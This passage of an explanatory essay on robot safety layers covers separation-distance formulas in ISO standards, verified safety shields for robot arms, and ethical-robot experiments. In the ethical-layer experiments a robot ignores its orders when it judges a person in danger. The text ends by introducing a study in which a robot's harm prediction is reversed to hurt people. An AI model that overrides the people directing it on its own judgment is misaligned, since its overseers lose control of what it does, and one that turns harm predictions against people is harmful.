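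To find the arm's reaction time and deceleration, the team drove it past a light-beam sensor at various speeds and measured how far past the sensor it stopped. It overran by 215 millimetres at 1.0 metre per second and by 628 millimetres, nearly three times as far, at 2.0 metres per second. The robot took 0.113 seconds to react to a stop signal, and the laser scanners and their data links added 0.251 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 0.58 metres during the combined delay, before the arm began to slow. The team had not tried to speed up the data links and warns that such delays would be unacceptable in a real installation.

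Two members of the team, Marvel and Norcross, later wrote guidance for engineers, *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (2016). They analyse the inputs of the published formula, report tests of it and discuss how to use it around people. They assign the monitoring to observer systems outside the robot, which fits the idea of a separate stop layer. Marvel had already proposed a way to grade failures in *Performance Metrics of Speed and Separation Monitoring in Shared Workspaces* (2013). His metric draws one boundary around the robot and another around the obstacle, and if the two overlap, it measures how much of the volume has been penetrated. An arm that stops a centimetre late therefore scores better than one that barely slows down. The metric also covers lost productivity, because a robot that never moves would otherwise get a perfect score.

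The 2011 trials show that the formula can work on a real arm, but they were an easy test in some respects. The mannequin rolled along the robot's line of travel and never stumbled or reached out. Szabo and colleagues had also written software to find areas hidden from the scanners but had not yet connected it to the controller. The United States still has no agreed way to run such tests, and StandICT.eu lists a US technical report on methods for validating separation distances as under development.

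### What the standards now require

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-2, the part of the robot standard for companies that install robots, listed speed and separation monitoring as one of four ways for people and robots to work together. It gave no details of the method, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. ISO/TS 15066 supplied the formula in 2016, but as a technical specification it only supplemented the standard. The 2025 edition has its own clause on the method and puts the separation distance in Annex L, which ISO marks as normative, so a company that claims to meet the standard has to follow it. Hartmann and colleagues add that the instruction handbook must now include the number of people and the stopping distances the monitoring relies on, and the response times of the safety functions.

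ISO 13855 is the more general standard for placing light curtains, scanners and other safeguards around machines of any kind. It grew out of a European standard of 1998, and its third edition appeared on 21 November 2024, as SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025) recounts. Motion and Mechatronics' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025), based on material from the safety company Pilz, gives the new formula for a fixed safeguard:

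S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

K is the approach speed and T is the time from detection until the machine stops. An engineer who measures T must use the longest of ten measurements, while one who calculates it must add a tolerance.

The new edition keeps the human speeds of 2.0 metres per second for a hand or arm and 1.6 for walking. The engineer first calculates the distance using the higher speed. If it is more than 500 millimetres, the engineer may recalculate with the lower speed but may not go below 500. For example, a stopping time of 0.2 seconds and a reach supplement of 150 millimetres give 550 millimetres at the higher speed. The lower speed gives 470, which the engineer must raise to 500.

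The distance terms changed more. DDS replaces C, the old reach allowance. Markus Erdorf of the sensor maker Leuze explains in *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (Controls Drives Automation, 2025) that engineers must now consider reaching over, through and under the detection field. The old edition had no calculation for a person reaching under a light curtain. Z adds supplements for the scanner's measurement error and, on vehicles, for brake wear.

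The 2024 edition also introduces a dynamic separation distance for moving hazards, which adds a term for the machine's travel while it reacts and brakes. With the figures from the worked example, this term comes to 0.25 metres, the same as Sr and Ss together. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) has separate rules for known and unknown directions of approach. The distinction matters because a robot that ignores direction stays stopped while a person walks away from it, as NIST's did.

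For industrial arms, ISO 10218-2 takes precedence over ISO 13855 where the two differ, because it is the standard for that type of machine. But Hartmann and colleagues report that the new edition of ISO 10218-2 excludes the mobility of robots mounted on driverless trucks and other mobile platforms. ISO lists the dynamic distance as an addition for mobile applications, so that calculation is more relevant to an arm that drives through a warehouse.

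### Runners, falls and lunges

The formula can give too short a distance if a person moves faster than the speed entered into it. Suppose the worker in the example runs towards the arm at 3 metres per second, and the layer issues the stop when she is 1.19 metres away. She reaches the arm after about 0.32 seconds, while it is still moving at 0.3 metres per second. The arm has lost most of its speed by then, so the stop still makes the collision less severe. Entering her running speed into the formula would avoid this collision, but the layer would then issue the stop at 1.75 metres for everyone, including people who are only walking past.

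People can also exceed the limit without running. If a person 1.7 metres tall topples like a rigid pole, the head reaches a horizontal speed of about 2.7 metres per second and can end up 1.7 metres closer to the robot, while the feet hardly move. A scanner at ankle height would register a person standing still until the body reached the scanning plane. When someone lunges to catch a slipping part, the speed of the arm adds to that of the trunk, so the hand can travel faster than either of the standard speeds.

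Designers sometimes assume lower human speeds than the standards do. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses 0.8 metres per second because the workspace is small, and calls the resulting distance conservative. Assuming constant deceleration and the paper's other figures, that distance is about 0.35 metres. It would be 0.63 metres at the 2.0 metres per second that ISO 13855 uses for hands. A small workspace keeps people from walking quickly but does not slow their hands, which come closest to the robot in these experiments.

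### When the robot takes longer to stop

A robot's stopping distance also varies with its pose and load. An arm at full stretch with a heavy part in its gripper is harder to stop than the same arm folded and empty. If the arm in the example can brake only half as hard, it takes 0.6 seconds to stop from 1.0 metre per second. The protective separation distance then grows from 1.19 to 1.82 metres, so a layer that still used 1.19 would stop the robot too late.

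The basic calculation also assumes that the robot keeps a steady speed until it brakes. An arm that has just begun a movement may still be accelerating when the stop signal goes out. If it gains speed at 3 metres per second squared during the 0.1-second reaction time, it starts braking from 1.3 metres per second and needs a distance of 1.45 metres.

An engineer can use the worst-case load and pose for every calculation, which is simple but makes the zone too large for most of the robot's work. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* instead calculates the space the robot could sweep through if it had to stop at a given point on its path, including the tool and whatever is attached to it. This saves floor space, but the stop layer then needs the robot's position on its path and details of what it is carrying. If the layer gets the load's weight from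 the planner, it is no longer independent, because a planner that wrongly reports an empty gripper can make it underestimate the stopping distance. The layer has to measure the load itself or assume the heaviest one.

### Assuming a speed or measuring it

Assuming a fixed human speed has a similar drawback, because the arm in the example has to keep 1.19 metres away even from a worker standing still with her back to it. Some installations avoid continuous monitoring by running the robot slowly all the time. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that this lengthens every work cycle, because the robot's speed has to suit the most dangerous situation possible at that workplace.

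With measured speeds, the required distance can shrink when people are still. If the worker is standing still, her travel drops to zero, leaving 0.55 metres. But she may start to move just after the measurement. If she accelerates from rest to walking speed in half a second, she covers 0.26 metres in the 0.4 seconds the robot needs to stop. That uses up most of the 0.30 metres set aside for her reach and for position errors. A tracker may also be slow to register the change. The one at NIST smoothed its readings with a filter that assumed constant velocity, which is least accurate when someone suddenly starts walking.

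A designer can instead combine the measured speed with a limit on how quickly people can accelerate. For the standing worker, this gives 0.55 + 0.26 = 0.81 metres. The robot can work 0.38 metres closer to her than it could with a fixed speed, and she can still step forward without using up the other allowances.

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) also use data on the person's acceleration. They argue that assuming the person moves at a constant velocity leads to poor predictions of the smallest gap between person and robot, and to needless stops. Their controller calculates the smallest gap that would occur if the robot began a worst-case stop, then adjusts the robot's motion to keep that gap above the required distance. They compared two versions with a standard industrial monitoring module, in simulation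 and on a real industrial arm. The second version mainly adjusts the robot's speed and keeps it near its planned path, with a mean path error 63% lower than the first version's. The 63% figure doesn't measure how many needless stops either version avoids relative to the industrial module.

Acceleration is also harder to measure than speed. A system that tracks positions needs at least three readings to estimate it. If the readings are 0.1 seconds apart and each may be off by one centimetre, the estimate can be wrong by up to 4 metres per second squared, which is more than the acceleration of the worker in the example. Averaging over more readings reduces the error, but the system then takes longer to detect that someone has started to move.

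## Checking each command against every motion a person could make

The separation formula gives one distance for the whole robot. It treats a gripper moving away from a worker the same as an elbow swinging towards her, and her hand the same as her head. A finer check takes the planner's commands one at a time and tests whether the robot, after carrying out the next one, could still stop before any part of it touched any part of her body.

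Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, built such a check for a robot arm and called it a safety shield. Their planner uses reinforcement learning, which means it tries out motions and receives a reward for reaching a target. It makes many bad attempts before good ones, so it needs a separate system that can block the bad ones.

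### One cycle of the shield

Every 200 milliseconds, the planner chooses a new target position for the arm's six joints. The shield runs every 4 milliseconds, so it can intervene up to 50 times during a single action. While the arm carries out one step, the shield prepares the next:

1. It takes the next 4 milliseconds of motion towards the planner's target.
2. It adds a failsafe trajectory, a braking motion that would bring the arm from the end of that step to a standstill. The arm would brake along the path it is already following, so it wouldn't swerve.
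3. It computes the person's reachable occupancy, which is all the space her body could occupy before the arm is at rest if none of her joints moves faster than 2 metres per second. It also computes the space the arm would sweep through.
4. If the two spaces stay apart, the arm carries out the step. If they overlap, the arm follows the failsafe trajectory from the last check that succeeded.

The shield builds both spaces from capsules, which are cylinders with a half-sphere at each end. A capsule is a line segment with a radius, so two capsules overlap when the shortest distance between their segments is no more than the sum of their radii. This is quick to compute, and a complete check took 0.5 milliseconds on average.

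With the braking limits in the paper, a joint turning at its top speed of 2 radians per second needs about 0.225 seconds to stop. A hand can cover 45 centimetres in that time, so a capsule that starts with a 10-centimetre radius around the worker's forearm has to grow to a radius of 55 centimetres, plus an allowance for measurement error. At half the speed, the joint stops in 0.125 seconds and the radius grows to only 35 centimetres, so a slower arm can work closer to her.

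### Why the guarantee holds

The shield guarantees that a moving arm never touches a person. The proof is by induction. The arm starts with a stored trajectory that ends in a standstill and that the shield has verified against every permitted human motion, and each cycle leaves the arm with such a trajectory.

- **At the start**, the arm is at rest, so its stored trajectory is to stay where it is.
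- **If a check succeeds**, the arm carries out the step. The failsafe trajectory that the shield has just verified becomes the stored one.
- **If a check fails**, the arm begins the trajectory it had already stored. The rest of that trajectory still ends in a standstill.

The statement therefore holds in every later cycle. An old check stays valid when the person moves because the reachable occupancy it used already included every place she could have moved to, and a new measurement can only narrow that occupancy down.

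The proof does not depend on the competence of the planner, which chose its actions at random during the first 5,000 steps of training. The proof also does not guarantee that the arm will finish its task, since it also holds for an arm that never moves.

### What the proof takes for granted

The premise that the arm starts from rest is the easiest to satisfy. But if the shield's computer restarts while the arm is moving, the shield has no stored trajectory, and something else has to stop the arm.

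The proof also treats a stopped robot as safe. This is reasonable for an arm bolted to a table, although people can still walk into it. But a walking robot that stops mid-stride may fall on someone.

The shield checks each command against every motion a person could make below 2 metres per second. It overestimates people's abilities in one respect, because it allows for a hand reversing direction instantly, which is impossible. Like the separation formula, it underestimates how fast people can move when they fall or lunge.

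The sensors must also locate every joint of the person's body within a known error. A motion-capture system, which tracks reflective markers on the body, can do this in a laboratory. But a visitor without markers would have no capsules, so the shield would treat the space she occupies as empty. Thumm and Althoff note that the method also works with a light curtain, although the robot then moves more cautiously.

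General-purpose vision models are not yet a substitute for this check. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, 2026) tested three models that take in images and text. The models had to classify a robot as safely separated, in collision or about to collide, and to warn of collisions in advance. The best score on either task was 56%, using a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A human expert scored 74% on the same clips, so the clips may not show enough to settle every case.

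The 2022 shield assumes the arm follows its commanded path exactly. Real arms deviate slightly, and a heavy load can lengthen the braking distance. A shield can enlarge the arm's capsules to cover these errors, but the designer must then determine the largest possible error for every load.

Finally, each check has to finish in time. The average check takes 0.5 milliseconds, well within the 4-millisecond cycle, but the slowest could take much longer. A late result need not be dangerous, because the arm can treat a missing result as a failed check and begin its stored failsafe trajectory. This works only if the part that executes the trajectory keeps running when the part that performs the checks freezes.

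### The 2022 experiments

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation. They took a recording of a real person walking up to a table and using a wrench, and varied its starting position by up to 20 centimetres and its starting time by up to a second. They trained two planners with identical settings for 6,000 episodes each, one with the shield and one without. An episode ended when the arm reached its target, collided or ran out of time.

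When the targets were random, the unshielded arm had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes, while the shielded arm had none. By the end of training, both reached about 65% of their targets, although the unshielded planner learned slightly faster. About 10% of the shielded arm's episodes ended because the simulated person walked into it while it stood still. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way to the target.

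In another experiment, the person stood in the arm's most direct path. The unshielded arm collided in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about 25% of episodes later, and it never learned to get around the person. The shielded arm had no dangerous collisions and learned to go around. Since a collision ended the episode, the unshielded planner had few chances to discover a detour.

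The simulation largely satisfied the proof's premises, so the absence of dangerous collisions was expected. The shield got the person's position from the simulator, and the recording showed ordinary work. The experiments are good evidence that the software does what the proof describes, but they don't test whether the premises hold in a factory. The paper doesn't report how often the shield stopped the arm.

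### Any motion and expected motion

The shield grew out of an earlier planner that handled human speed differently. Beckert, Pereira and Althoff (2017), in *Online verification of multiple safety criteria for a robot trajectory*, required every motion to meet two criteria:

- If the person moves as expected, at no more than 1.6 metres per second, the arm is at rest before she can reach it.
- If she makes any movement at all that a broader model of the human body allows, every point on the arm is below a preset speed by the time she can reach it.

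A test used a real arm moving objects between fixed positions, while six cameras tracked markers on a person's upper body. When the safety criterion required a full stop and allowed for any possible movement, the person had to stand 2 to 3 metres away to avoid holding up the robot. When the criterion allowed only for expected movement, people could work nearby, but if someone moved faster than 1.6 metres per second, it was no longer clear that the arm had stopped in time. With both criteria together, the arm worked mostly as it had under the expected-movement criterion and slowed down when someone was close.

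The preset speed was 0.25 metres per second in one trial, following the ISO robot standard of the time, and 0.1 in another. An arm moving at either speed can still touch someone, so the second criterion relies on a different idea of harm from the first.

### Contact or injury

A stop layer can treat any contact with a moving robot as harmful, or only contact harder than the affected body part can withstand.

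The contact definition can be checked with geometry alone, but it makes handing over an object awkward. When a worker reaches for the part in the gripper, the arm has to stop before her fingers arrive, and it can't move again until her hand is far enough away. Under the injury definition, the arm can slowly bring the part into contact with her palm.

An engineer can set the limit as a force, a pressure or an energy. An arm with effective mass m (the mass a person would feel at the point of impact) and speed v has kinetic energy T = ½mv². If the body part behaves like a spring of stiffness K, the peak force is F = √(2KT). For example, an energy of 0.49 joules and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre give a peak force of about 271 newtons. Halving the speed halves the force. Pressure is force divided by area, so an edge does more damage than a flat surface at the same force.

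*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) adds energy limits to the 2022 shield and names the result SARA shield. If contact with a body part is possible, the shield checks that the arm's energy would be below the limit for that part. The table gives some of these limits. Its speeds are calculated for an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms, the value at the contact point in one of the paper's experiments.

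| Contact | Energy limit | Corresponding speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface, chest | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s |
| Blunt surface, hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Blunt surface, face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Edge, hand free to move | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Edge, hand clamped | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

Clamping matters because a hand against a table can't move away with the arm as a free hand can. The shield rules out clamping between the arm and a surface if the person can't reach that surface in time, if the gap is wider than the body part, or if the arm is moving away from the surface. Otherwise it applies the stricter limit. It also checks for clamping between two parts of the arm, and for cases where the arm could trap both hands at once.

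These limits also suggest that the fixed speed of 0.25 metres per second may be too high. At that speed, an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, which is more than the limit for the face and over six times the limit for a hand clamped by an edge.

### How good the limits are

The limits for blunt contact come from the ISO standard. According to Thumm and colleagues, experiments in which clamped volunteers reported when pressure became painful seem to support these limits, but the results vary widely. For sharp shapes, the team draws on laboratory studies of skin damage. One found that the ISO limits were too high to prevent damage from sharp or edged contact during clamping. A later one found that serious skin injuries occurred at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher when the body part was free to move than when it was clamped. To use these results, the team had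 to assume that human skin resembles the skin of animal dew claws.

The energy limit for a blunt surface is conservative and guards against pain, while the limit for a wedge comes from tests of skin injury. A wedge is therefore not safer just because its limit is higher, at 2.0 joules compared with 0.49 for a blunt surface when the hand is free to move. An arm could stay within the wedge limit and still cause pain.

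The injury guarantee also assumes that people don't actively move into harmful contact with the arm. A hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms moving at 1.6 metres per second carries 0.77 joules. This exceeds the blunt limit for the hand even if the arm is stationary, so restricting the arm's speed can't prevent such a contact.

### What the injury definition gains

To measure how much each approach reduces a robot arm's progress, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. The real arm stood still during the recordings. The team then simulated an arm moving back and forth through the same space and measured how much of its path it completed compared with an arm that had no protection.

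| Method | Share of path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever someone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment, as in the 2022 shield | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

These figures are for a blunt gripper. The tasks kept people close to the arm, so a fixed zone was bound to do badly. The differences would be smaller in a cell that people enter only occasionally. A trial on a real arm compared two of the methods and gave results similar to those above, with 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for stopping at the last safe moment. None of the five tasks was a handover, although a handover needs the arm to be able to keep moving slowly near a hand.

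The team also made the arm strike a force-measuring device that imitated five clamped body parts. They tested each body part with four gripper shapes, five times per combination, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. These tests show that the arm slowed enough but not whether it could detect a person, because the team entered the position of the simulated body part by hand. The shield limits only the initial impact, so a separate force sensor on the arm, which triggered a reaction within 100 milliseconds, had to limit the squeezing that followed.

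To test contact with a body part that is free to move, the team had the arm strike a pendulum and calculated the energy from the height of its swing. All the results were below the limits, but this is weaker evidence because the swing reflects only the energy that the impact turns into motion. At higher speeds the pendulum rose much less than expected, possibly because the collision wasn't fully elastic. In a real collision, some of that missing energy would go into deforming tissue.

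### Does worst-case prediction freeze the robot?

A common objection to these shields is that a robot will hardly move if it allows for everything a person might do. The objection is supported by the 2017 trials, where the person had to stand 2 to 3 metres away, and by the 59.2% figure for the 2022 shield. Changing the definition of harm recovers much of the lost movement, but only where contact is acceptable. Researchers have also tried to improve the planner, the set of motions that count as safe, and the prediction of the person.

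**Planning around the shield.** A planner that ignores the shield keeps proposing motions that the shield blocks. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) gives the planner a model of the shield and a prediction of what the person will probably do, so it can choose a route on which the shield is less likely to intervene. The shield still guards against the worst case, so a wrong prediction delays the robot but does not weaken the safety guarantee.

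Hu and colleagues tested this on simulated cars, using recorded paths of human drivers. In one scenario, the robot car stayed behind another vehicle until that vehicle changed lanes, then overtook it. A planner that avoided collisions but ignored the shield triggered more emergency manoeuvres. Across the scenarios, SHARP improved performance by at least 16% on average. The idea should carry over to robot arms, since the planner in the 2022 experiments also learned to take a detour when trained with the shield, but whether the gain would be as large is unknown.

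**Learned safe sets.** Requiring every short plan to end in a standstill makes an arm slow, because it has to be ready to brake early. A less restrictive rule requires the plan to end in a state from which the arm can still avoid danger. Engineers call a set of such states control-invariant if, from every state in it, some command keeps the arm in the set. Computing the exact set for a robot arm is generally infeasible, so researchers train neural networks to approximate it.

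Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Terminal Constraints*, trained a network on 600,000 examples to estimate how fast an arm can move in a given position and direction and still stop safely. They then ran 400 simulations per method, in which an arm had to reach a target close to a ball and the ground. The method that had to plan a complete stop never failed, but its combined measure of distance from the target and control effort was more than 30% above the optimum. For the most reliable method that used the network's estimates, this measure was about 18% above the optimum, and the method failed in fewer than 2% of runs when its safety margin was above 30%.

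That is a poor tradeoff if a failure can mean hitting a person. Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee no longer holds if the set is not exactly control-invariant, and a trained network can't generally ensure this. Their obstacles were also stationary. A learned set makes more sense as part of the planner, with a conventional shield behind it.

In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) replace the standard's fixed limit on human speed with a learned prediction of the person's motion from two cameras, which also removes the need for markers. They measure the prediction's errors on recordings kept out of training, then draw a sphere around each predicted joint large enough to contain nearly all such errors. The resulting spaces are 7.6 times smaller by volume than those based on the speed limit.

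In exchange, the guarantee becomes statistical. The team puts the rate of dangerous failures below 9.5 in 10 million per hour, with 99.999% confidence. This is just inside the range for PL d, which they describe as necessary but not sufficient for that grade. The figure applies to people who move like those in the test data and spend 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's workspace. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, the bound for someone who worked there continuously would be about 26 times higher, or 2.5 in 100,000 per hour, in the range for PL a, the lowest grade. The method also assumes only one person is present.

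A person who stumbles may move in ways that the data hardly cover. The system therefore checks for unfamiliar inputs and, when it finds one, keeps using its earlier prediction instead of stopping at once. This reduced interruptions by 24%, but it works only briefly because the earlier prediction covers a short period.

### Shields on robots driven by vision-language-action models

The induction makes no assumptions about the planner, so a vision-language-action model could replace the planner in the 2022 experiments without changing the proof. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a 2025 survey, confirms that physical safety during contact still comes from a conventional downstream control layer, not the language model.

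*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) added a shield to a vision-language-action (VLA) model without retraining it. Five ellipsoids enclose the arm's gripper, wrist and forearm, and another encloses a hazardous object. The shield filters each command to keep the arm's ellipsoids out of the object's. In simulations with six kinds of hazard motion, the collision rate fell from 65.62% to 27.27%, and the share of tasks completed without a collision rose from 29.35% to 50.43%.

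A collision rate of 27% would be unacceptable if the hazard were a person. Some features of the design are possible causes. A depth camera measures the hazard's shape only once, at the start, and the shield then tracks only its centre, so the ellipsoid may no longer fit if the hazard turns. The upper arm has no ellipsoid. Computing time is a less likely cause, since 99% of the checks took no more than 2.2 milliseconds, while even a shortened call to the planner took 177 milliseconds.

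*ShieldVLA* (2026) has a similar name but works during training. A learned model estimates which states can no longer be made safe, and training concentrates safety corrections on those states. Like safety training for a language model, this may produce a better planner, but it doesn't add a stop layer.

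## Harms that distance does not measure

The light curtain, the separation formula and the shields all guard against a moving robot touching a person. But a robot can also injure someone without touching them, and a stationary robot can injure someone who walks into it. In each case below, a stop layer that checks only distance and speed would let the robot continue.

| What happens | Why a distance check allows it | What the layer would have to know |
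|---|---|---|
| A box slips from the gripper at a high shelf and falls on a worker standing clear of the arm | The arm is too far away to touch him | How objects fall |
| The robot throws a part across an aisle | The arm stays far from everyone | Where the part will land and who is there |
| The robot holds a blade still while someone walks towards it | A robot at rest counts as safe | That the object is sharp |
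| The robot pours bleach into a bucket of acidic cleaner | Nobody is near the arm | What the liquids are, and that together they release chlorine |
| The robot goes on sorting parcels while someone walks towards an open shaft | The robot is nowhere near her | What will happen to her if the robot does nothing |

### Physics, objects and inaction

If a five-kilogram box slips from a robot's gripper at a height of three metres, it hits the head of a 1.7-metre-tall worker half a second later with 64 joules of energy. That is nearly 600 times SARA shield's limit for a blunt blow to the face. Stopping the robot does not help once the box is falling. The stop layer therefore has to assume that the gripper could fail at any moment, and keep the robot from carrying loads above people.

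An engineer can treat a dropped load as a distance problem by adding the floor where it could land to the space the layer treats as occupied by the robot. A load that slips from a gripper moving sideways at one metre per second, two metres above the floor, lands about 0.64 metres further along, so the engineer can add that strip of floor, with some extra for bouncing.

Throws are harder because the object may travel beyond the range of the sensors. In his Scientific American article *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, Matthias Scheutz, whose laboratory develops robots that can refuse orders, describes a child telling a robot to throw a ball out of a window. The ball may land harmlessly in the yard, or in a busy street where it may make a driver swerve.

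Scheutz also describes a kitchen robot that gets an order to lift a knife and walk forward while it is standing behind a chef. A distance check can catch this if it counts the knife as part of the arm. But stopping doesn't help if the robot is already standing still with the knife out and the chef steps back onto the blade. In a factory cell with one tool, an engineer can record at installation that the tool is sharp. A household robot picks up whatever is on the counter, so the layer has to recognise objects, with all the difficulties of recognising people. The bleach is even harder to catch, because the robot makes the same movement when it pours water.

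The danger comes from the open shaft, not the robot. To count this as harm, the layer has to compare what happens if the robot acts with what happens if it doesn't. A layer that can only halt the robot couldn't use that comparison anyway.

### The consequence engine

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), from the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, widens the prediction with a "consequence engine", a simulator of the robot and its surroundings that runs alongside the ordinary controller. The engine simulates each available action, scores the outcome for the robot and for any person nearby, and passes the scores to the part of the controller that selects actions.

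In one example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means falling in.

| Robot's action | Outcome for robot | Outcome for person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right, into the person's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If all the actions leave the person equally safe, the robot takes one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the least bad outcome for the person, which here means bumping into her. If she will fall in no matter what the robot does, the actions count as equally safe for her, and only the robot's own safety affects the choice.

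The team tested the engine on e-pucks, which are hand-sized wheeled robots. A second e-puck stood in for the person. It drove straight ahead and swerved around obstacles, but it could not sense the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real time and restarted every half second, so it could simulate about 300 seconds per cycle. Since the engine simulated each action ten seconds ahead, it could test about 30 actions per cycle.

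On its own, the robot avoided the hole in every run. When the e-puck standing in for a person was heading for the hole, the robot left its path, cut in front of the stand-in and made it swerve to safety, also in every run. The rescues worked because the stand-in was programmed to avoid obstacles, whereas a person might walk round the robot or trip over it. A stop layer based on distance would probably have prevented the rescues by halting the robot as it approached the stand-in.

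Winfield presents the engine as a kind of veto. In Robohub's *Ethical robots*, he describes a design that blocks unsafe actions and leaves the controller to choose among the rest, and another Robohub article stresses that the engine only rules out actions. This is a fair description of the runs without a second robot. In the rescue trials, however, the engine did part of the planner's job. Its rule left only actions that helped the stand-in, and blocking 29 of 30 actions amounts to choosing the thirtieth. The software also favoured actions that brought the robot closer to an e-puck in danger.

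### The ethical layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. One NAO had what they called an ethical layer, and another stood in for the person. The arena had two small tables, and the experimenters had designated one as dangerous.

About once a second, the layer used the stand-in's gaze to infer which table it was heading for. It then simulated sending the robot to either table or to one of three points on the stand-in's path, leaving out any destination the robot could not reach first. In the simulation, both robots stopped if they came within half a metre of each other. The layer scored the stand-in's safety as

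I = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is its final distance in metres from the dangerous table. The score is 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. If it was 0.75 or less, which means a distance of 36 centimetres or less, the layer ignored the robot's own safety and any orders. It overrode the controller only when the best action beat the next best by at least 0.2, so that small measurement errors wouldn't make the robot keep changing course.

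In four experiments, with five plotted trials each, the robot:

1. avoided the dangerous table when it had no orders;
2. went to that table when the stand-in ordered it to;
3. blocked the stand-in's way to the dangerous table;
4. did the same when it had orders to go to the other table, then carried out the order.

In Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment, the stand-in for a person moved at no more than 3 centimetres per second and the robot at 8. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover more than half the length of the arena between two cycles of the layer. Vanderelst and Winfield call the model of the human potentially the most challenging component. They assumed that people walk in straight lines and stop when a robot gets in the way.

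### Two people in danger

In a third trial with the e-pucks, two stand-ins headed for the hole from equal distances. Winfield (2014) reports 33 runs in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*. The robot rescued one stand-in in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, although it had time to save at least one. Videos showed that it sometimes "dithers", starting towards one stand-in, then turning towards the other and reaching neither in time. Small differences in starting position and timing broke the tie in the successful runs.

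The team deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two because they thought ethicists should write it. That is reasonable when the question is whose life comes first. But the dithering also had a simpler cause. The engine started afresh every half second, and nothing committed the robot to a rescue it had begun. Choosing at random and sticking to the choice would probably have saved more of the stand-ins.

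The ethical layer failed differently. In their preprint *An architecture for ethical robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) sent two stand-ins for people towards two dangerous tables at different speeds. The robot should have stopped the faster one first and then gone after the slower one. Instead it went for the slower one, which its designers hadn't foreseen.

The scoring explains why. Suppose the robot can stop the slower stand-in one metre from danger or the faster one 30 centimetres from danger. Rescuing the slower one scores 1.00 and rescuing the faster one scores 0.62, while the stand-in left behind scores 0.08 either way. The layer added up the scores for one action at a time, so it could not count a later rescue of the other stand-in.

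A layer that only halts the robot doesn't have to choose between people in this way, because one halt protects everyone the robot was about to hit.

### What the verification covered

Vanderelst and Winfield hoped that formal verification would catch such surprises. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, had already applied it to a version of the consequence engine. They used model checking, in which a program checks whether a stated property holds in every possible execution of a system. Since the original engine could not run inside their checker, they wrote a simpler engine in less than a week.

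They first put this engine in a world of 25 squares, with a hole in the middle, a robot and two simulated people. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It also proved that if the robot registered a person in danger and had a clear path to that person, the person never fell in.

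It could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. A further calculation showed that the first person never fell and the second fell with a probability of about 72%. The difference was an accident of the layout, because the robot's first move always took it to a far corner, with the hole between it and the second person.

For the second model, Dennis and colleagues removed the environment. The engine chose among four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes: the person in the hole, the robot in the hole, the person in a collision, or the robot in a collision. This gave 16 combinations per action and 65,536 in total. Checking them all proved that the engine never selected an action predicted to put the person in the hole unless every other action would do the same.

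The result is solid evidence about the rule that ranks the outcomes, but not about whether the predicted outcomes are correct, because the second model was given them. The team acknowledges that the simulator limits what such an engine can do. The dithering could not have appeared in the first model either, because on the grid the robot completes any rescue in a single step and has no time to change course halfway.

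In the later paper *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues again put the reasoning in a separate layer. The verified examples in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) include a person approaching a hazard.

### Reversing the score

A machine that can predict what will hurt someone can also use that prediction to hurt them. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) demonstrated this with a guessing game played by two NAO robots. Their arena had two buttons, one that gave a reward and one that gave a penalty. The first robot, standing in for a person, picked a button without information about which gave the reward. The second had that information and could go to either button, point to either or do nothing. It predicted the result of each option, including that the first robot would follow its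 pointing.

Each option got one score for the person, q_h, and one for the robot, q_e. A single line of code determined how the robot used them:

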